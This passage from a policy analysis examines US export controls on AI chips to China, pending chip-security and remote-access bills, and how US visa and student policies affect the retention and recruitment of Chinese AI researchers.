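The November rule on overseas data centres is the largest recent change in enforcement. Commerce issued it as an "interim final rule", which took effect without the usual public comment period (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Its stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

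Well before the February licensing deadline, the market had already reacted. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the research firm was tracking $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business by early December. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Shipments already on their way may continue until 21 December.

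Chinese developers may respond by training at home and using foreign data centres for inference, because a site with fewer than about 760 H200s needs no licence under the rule and can serve users but is much too small for frontier training. The rule will hurt companies that have money but no chips of their own. Leong (2026), in *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang*, introduces an interview in which The Information's Asia bureau chief discusses why DeepSeek and Moonshot now have more money than compute to spend it on.

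A total ban on rental would give up an advantage of renting chips over selling them. The United States can cut off access to a rented chip when relations worsen or a customer breaks the terms, but it cannot take back an H200 sold to a buyer in Shanghai. Rhodium Group's looser policy would keep this advantage by letting Chinese companies rent only from large American cloud providers. But Chinese companies would keep the models they trained on rented chips after access ends.

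### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon make parts of this policy harder for a president to reverse. In July lawmakers moved to add the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The leaders of both chambers agreed to the plan, and Tim Scott gave the last approval it needed on 3 December (Al-Eqtisadiah, *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century (Faisal), so the measures have a good chance of becoming law if they stay in the final text.

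The Overwatch Act would leave H200 sales to case-by-case decisions, so the number of chips sold would still be undecided. The MATCH Act better addresses the objection that chip bans help Huawei, because it targets the machines that Chinese chipmakers need.

The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported AI chips. One option is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so if a server in Singapore received a reply in less than 17 milliseconds, the chip would have to be closer than Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

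Inspections of the buyer's data centre are another option. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill calls them "periodic" and does not require surprise visits, so the buyer could remove anything incriminating before the auditors arrive. The American Action Forum doubts that officials can track chips at scale. But Nvidia privately told Bill Foster, a congressman behind the bill, that the bill's tracking requirements were technically feasible, even as the industry opposed it, according to an MIT Technology Review report relayed by Newsroom America. Tracking would not recover chips already in China or affect chips that stay in Malaysia while Chinese customers use them remotely.

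A separate bill on remote use, the Remote Access Security Act, has passed the House. It would bring cloud rental under export-control law, so the restriction would no longer depend on a Commerce Department rule. According to Nanos and colleagues, one gap remains because Chinese companies may legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. SemiAnalysis's *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) supports some restrictions but warns that badly designed ones would damage American interests.

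None of these measures would stop a Chinese developer from training on an American model's answers, a practice called distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which Feith also supports, would have the government identify foreign groups that extract the abilities of closed American models and warn the models' owners. If distillation explains much of why Chinese models stay so close to American ones, stricter chip controls will do less than their supporters expect until American companies can prevent distillation.

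## What the evidence means for US immigration policy

A researcher who settles in the United States joins the American workforce instead of China's. How much China loses depends on how easily the laboratory that would have hired that person can find a replacement.

The table compares two losses at the laboratory in the earlier example, which has as many researchers as its rival but one-twentieth of the compute. Here the laboratory has 300 technical staff, about as many as DeepSeek. In the first case, an engineer leaves and nobody fills the post. In the second, the research director leaves, and a weaker successor wastes a tenth of the compute on experiments the former director would have dismissed.

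| Elasticity s | Output lost with one engineer | Output lost with the director |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 2% |

The director is worth about seven engineers in the bottom row and about 600 in the top row, which is twice the whole staff. The wasted tenth is an invented figure, but the pattern does not depend on it. As compute becomes harder to replace with people, one engineer matters less and a good director matters more. Engineers are also easier to replace because China now has more applicants for AI jobs than openings.

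### How many leave

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, took a random sample of 175 papers accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of the papers' 675 authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working at an American institution. By 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers.

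China thus regained less than 2% of the group a year, during a period that included the pandemic and talk of banning all Chinese students. Similarly, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed at least five years, according to CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*. The group has only 100 people, so the margin of error is about seven percentage points either way. The method may also slightly overstate how many people stayed in the United States, because it classifies institutions by their headquarters. Someone who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would count as having stayed.

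The ten who went to China were unusually prominent. Two founded startups, two took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading universities. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot in 2023. If China mainly lacks research leaders, the 10% return rate understates how much it gained.

Moonshot's record gives a rough idea of how replaceable one founder is. In April 2026 its best model tied with Xiaomi's on the Artificial Analysis index, so China's top score would have been the same without Moonshot. In July its Kimi K3 came out three or four months behind the American frontier. The strongest recent Chinese alternative, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, was six months behind when it came out in June. This crude comparison suggests that Yang's return advanced China's frontier by between zero and about three months.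 The gain was smaller if his staff and chips would otherwise have gone to a rival.

### Why DeepSeek's authors look so different

The Hoover Institution found that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and it names retention as one of two problems for US policy.

The Hoover study's figure and Carnegie's can both be right, because Carnegie's study started with people in America and Hoover's started with people who had worked for a Chinese company. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 100 of them go home. A survey of all 1,000 would find a return rate of 10%. A survey of staff at Chinese companies includes only those who went home, so it would find a rate near 100%, even if 900 had returned. At a 10% return rate, a pool of 800 researchers would supply all 80 DeepSeek authors with any recorded US affiliation.

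Many of the 80 DeepSeek researchers may never have really emigrated, because most of the US affiliations in the 2025 study lasted only a year. The Hoover Institution reports that these 80 are the most accomplished group at DeepSeek, with an average of 4,108 citations. That average may be inflated because OpenAlex confuses people who share a name.

The Carnegie figure is a much better guide to whether America keeps the researchers it has. The Hoover data show that even a small share of a large pool of researchers can help staff a strong laboratory.

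### Researchers who never come

The United States may have more trouble attracting new researchers from China than keeping those who came earlier. Sheehan and Zhuang compare the 2019 conference with a repeat of the original study three years later. The table's 38% figure comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and its last figure is calculated from the others.

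| Share of sampled authors | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China, among all authors | 29% | Nearly half |
| At US institutions, among all authors | 59% | 42% |
| First degree from China, among those at US institutions | 27% | 38% |
| At US institutions, among those with a first degree from China | 56% | About a third |

Chinese-educated researchers at US institutions made up 16% of all authors in 2022 (38% of the 42% who worked at US institutions), the same share as in 2019. Their number probably rose, because the conference grew over those years. But the share of all Chinese-educated researchers who worked in America fell from 56% to about a third, because nearly all the growth in their numbers took place elsewhere, mostly in China. Liang Wenfeng's guess that slightly more than half of the smartest Chinese researchers go abroad seems closer to the 2019 figures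 than to those for 2022.

One reason is that Chinese researchers can now do frontier work at home. Sheehan and Zhuang write that five or ten years ago, China offered few chances to do it.

### The rules in December 2026

Most Chinese researchers at American AI laboratories first came to the United States on a student visa to attend university. They then work for up to three years under Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates take jobs in their field. Many later move to an H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers that an employer has to request. Since September 2025, the Trump administration has tried to restrict or charge for each of these steps.

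| Measure | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B fee | $100,000 for a new petition | Struck down in June; government appealing |
| Permanent H-1B fee | $103,265 for new visas under the annual cap | Proposed |
| OPT fees | $70,000 for the first period, $30,000 for each later one | Proposed in October |
| Limit on student stays | Four years at most | Overturned on 16 November |
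| Proclamation 10043 | Bars graduate students and researchers with ties to certain Chinese institutions | In force since 2020 |

President Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B fee on 19 September 2025. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000 (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). The government's reasons had little to do with China. In *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2025), the White House accuses employers of using the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers, and says this harms the economy and national security.

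Twenty states sued over the $100,000 H-1B visa fee, and in June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts ruled that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused in July to suspend his ruling because the government had not shown that it was likely to prove its authority to charge the fee, according to Mehta, in *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*. Trump nevertheless renewed his order imposing the fee in September, for another year.

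Even if the government wins, frontier laboratories could afford the fee. Over the visa's usual three-year first term, it comes to about $33,000 a year, less than a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers. Trump's order also generally exempted people already in the United States on student visas, and most young Chinese researchers would be in that group when they applied.

Universities would have to pay the OPT fees for those people. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) calculates that 67% of foreign students who finish a doctorate use OPT. A science graduate who used all three years would cost the university $100,000. The Department of Homeland Security expects universities to recommend only their most promising students. But if a star student left for Meta, the university would be paying for work that benefits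 Meta. Rich employers may find a way to reimburse universities, but startups and academic laboratories would find that harder.

The four-year limit on student stays would have hurt doctoral students most, since few finish in that time. The court found that the department had not shown how the rule would help it detect fraud, according to *Federal Court Overturns Rule Limiting International Higher Ed Workers’ Stays in U.S* (2026), published by UE, a union that represents graduate workers.

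Proclamation 10043 is the only measure in the table aimed at China. It applies to people who have studied or worked at institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Consulates have refused graduate applicants from Beihang University, the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, according to 虎嗅网's *赴美留学人数跌至6年来最低，美国科学界担忧不已* (2026). Other Chinese applicants in "critical fields" face extra screening.

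### What has happened to enrolment

The number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen for six years in a row, to 254,458 in the 2025–26 academic year. The fall is steepest among undergraduates, who matter least for AI. Their number dropped by half, from about 148,000 to 75,000, while the number of graduate students dropped by 17%, from about 137,000 to 114,000. The students who still come have also shifted towards subjects relevant to AI. 虎嗅网 reports that 23.3% of them, or about 59,000, now study mathematics or computing.

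The decline has recently spread well beyond China. New international enrolments fell 17.7% in 2025–26. A survey of 809 institutions found that they fell a further 15% in autumn 2026, and that the number of international graduate students also fell 15%. India accounts for much of the drop. The number of Indian graduate students fell 34% in 2025–26.

Visa rules explain only part of the drop in new international enrollments. Universities also blamed costs and competition from other countries, according to The Korea Times' *New international student enrollments in US plunge 15%* (2026). Researchers who get visas still need funded places, and cuts to federal research funding have reduced the number of doctoral places. At 42 leading research universities, the number of new doctoral students fell by 11%. MIT's new federal funding fell by more than 20% in a year, and its incoming graduate class is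 nearly 20% smaller than in 2024.

The effect on people already in America has been smaller so far. The number of graduates working under Optional Practical Training (OPT) rose 14% in 2025–26, to about 336,000, before falling 6% in autumn 2026, according to 凤凰网. In March 2025 the journal Nature surveyed more than 1,600 researchers in the United States, and about 75% said they were considering leaving, according to RIETI's *China in Transition*. But people who feel strongly are more likely to answer such a survey, and many who consider leaving may not go.

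Forecasts of the OPT fees' effect are imprecise. The Institute for Progress cites an economic estimate that they would reduce participation by between 23% and 99%. In its own survey, students said the fees would make them 40% to 80% less likely to try to stay. The institute opposes the fees, and students have an incentive to exaggerate their response, but even a 23% drop would be large.

All these changes will affect AI laboratories slowly. A student who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 would have finished around 2032. Enrolment figures are therefore mainly evidence about the depth of the two countries' workforces in the 2030s, and are of little use for predicting who will lead research teams next year.

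### How Beijing recruits and keeps researchers

The Chinese government has paid scientists abroad to come home since it started the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008. In 2023 Reuters reported that a successor programme, Qiming, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. For a junior researcher at OpenAI, such a bonus would cover the pay gap with DeepSeek for roughly two to five years, but it would mean little to anyone Meta wants to hire.

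In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa, which lets young foreigners with science or technology degrees apply without an employer. The visa does not affect most potential returnees, because Chinese citizens don't need one to go home. It could help those who have become US citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality and so they would need a visa.

Beijing also tries to stop people from leaving. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports. DeepSeek would have little reason to do this if it could easily replace its staff. However, the restrictions may be meant to protect secrets rather than retain talent, since an engineer who knows where DeepSeek gets its "noncompliant"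 chips would be a valuable witness for American prosecutors.

Travel limits may also deter the people Beijing most wants to attract, because a researcher in California who is considering a Chinese laboratory knows the move might be hard to reverse. Export controls on chips also discourage researchers from returning to China, since ambitious researchers want enough compute to run large experiments. To that extent, the controls help America keep its researchers as well as its lead in compute.

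### The case for openness

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, advise the US government to compete much harder to attract and keep the world's best researchers, and to improve science and mathematics teaching in schools. They argue that Americans have wrongly assumed the best people will always want to study and stay in the United States. They say China treats time abroad as a way for its researchers to learn advanced methods before coming home.

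Their 2026 update identifies a problem for American policy beyond retention, which is that China now trains frontier researchers who never pass through the United States. Visas can do little about this unless these researchers want to come. In the 2025 study, 53 of 211 DeepSeek authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its affiliated institutions, and no change in American rules would shut down that source of researchers. School reform is sensible for other reasons, but a ten-year-old who benefits from it will not be leading a research team before about 2045.

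The Carnegie results suggest that the US has more to gain from bringing in new researchers than from raising the stay rate, since nearly nine in ten already stay. Suppose 100 researchers arrive and 87 stay. Raising the stay rate to 95% would keep eight more, while admitting ten more people at the old rate would add about nine. Sheehan and Zhuang ask for more research grants, reliable visas for graduate students, and an environment in which people from China want to build their careers.

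The Institute for Progress makes a narrower argument about fraud, the government's stated reason for the OPT fees. An official investigation found more than 10,000 OPT participants, about 3% of the total, at suspicious employers, and the institute thinks the government could simply bar those employers. Alonso (2026) reports in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions* that the consultation had drawn nearly 9,000 comments when it closed in November. The American Council on Education objected that the fee does not distinguish between honest and dishonest universities.

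### The security case for restriction

Espionage is a real danger. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly founding a company in China.

Know-how that people carry home legally may matter more. Someone who has worked at OpenAI remembers which expensive experiments failed, and that knowledge is very useful to a laboratory without the chips to repeat them. Returning researchers therefore weaken chip controls, as smugglers do, and anyone who wants the controls to work has a reason to worry about who joins American laboratories.

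Restricting entry is an inefficient way to keep researchers from taking American experience to China. On the Carnegie figures, turning away 100 researchers would stop ten from doing so, but the United States would lose 87 others. Restriction could still be justified if the ten were worth far more than the 87, and two of the ten in Carnegie's data did found companies. But the 87 also include founders and professors. Many of the researchers turned away would also train and work in China instead.

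Restricting student visas is also a poor way to protect AI secrets. Doctoral research mostly ends up in published papers, while the valuable secrets are inside a few companies. Those companies can limit who sees their training code and watch for unusual downloads, measures that would also catch an American thief. US export rules already treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States.

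Suspicion can drive researchers to China. In 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. Several prominent cases against researchers collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. In a 2021 survey that Sheehan and Zhuang cite, 42% of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the US government. The most famous precedent is Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist in California who lost his security clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The United States deported him in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

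Proclamation 10043 is easier to defend than a general ban because it targets institutions with military links. But it still excludes applicants based on their university, so a Harbin graduate who wants to leave China for good is refused just like one who plans to return to a weapons laboratory.

### Visas under each view of China's shortage

If compute is the binding constraint, visas matter mainly because they strengthen American laboratories, which can put an extra researcher to work more productively than a Chinese laboratory with too few chips. In the example of a laboratory with one-twentieth of its rival's compute, an extra researcher would add about 110 times as much output at the rival if the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 0.5. The ratio falls to 4.5 at an elasticity of 1 and to 1.6 at 2, so the researcher is more productive in America in all three cases.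 China would still get part of the benefit by copying the researcher's discoveries.

If China's AI progress is limited mainly by its number of skilled researchers, discouraging Chinese students works against the chip controls. Washington would be sending back researchers China needs while withholding chips it can partly do without. The effect would build up over years, because a single engineer makes almost no difference.

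If China mainly lacks senior research leaders, US visas can affect its AI progress, but only through a few people. The total number of H-1Bs would matter less than quick permanent residence for experienced staff at frontier laboratories. Chinese citizens can wait years for a green card because US law limits how many go to people born in any one country. Researchers with uncertain status are easier for Tencent or ByteDance to recruit.

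However, a green card only keeps people who would rather stay. A visa can't match an offer like Tencent's to Yao Shunyu, which was to lead its language-model research. Sheehan and Zhuang describe researchers' reasons for returning as varied and often personal. They do not report how many of their ten researchers left because of visa trouble, so their findings don't show how far immigration policy could slow China down.
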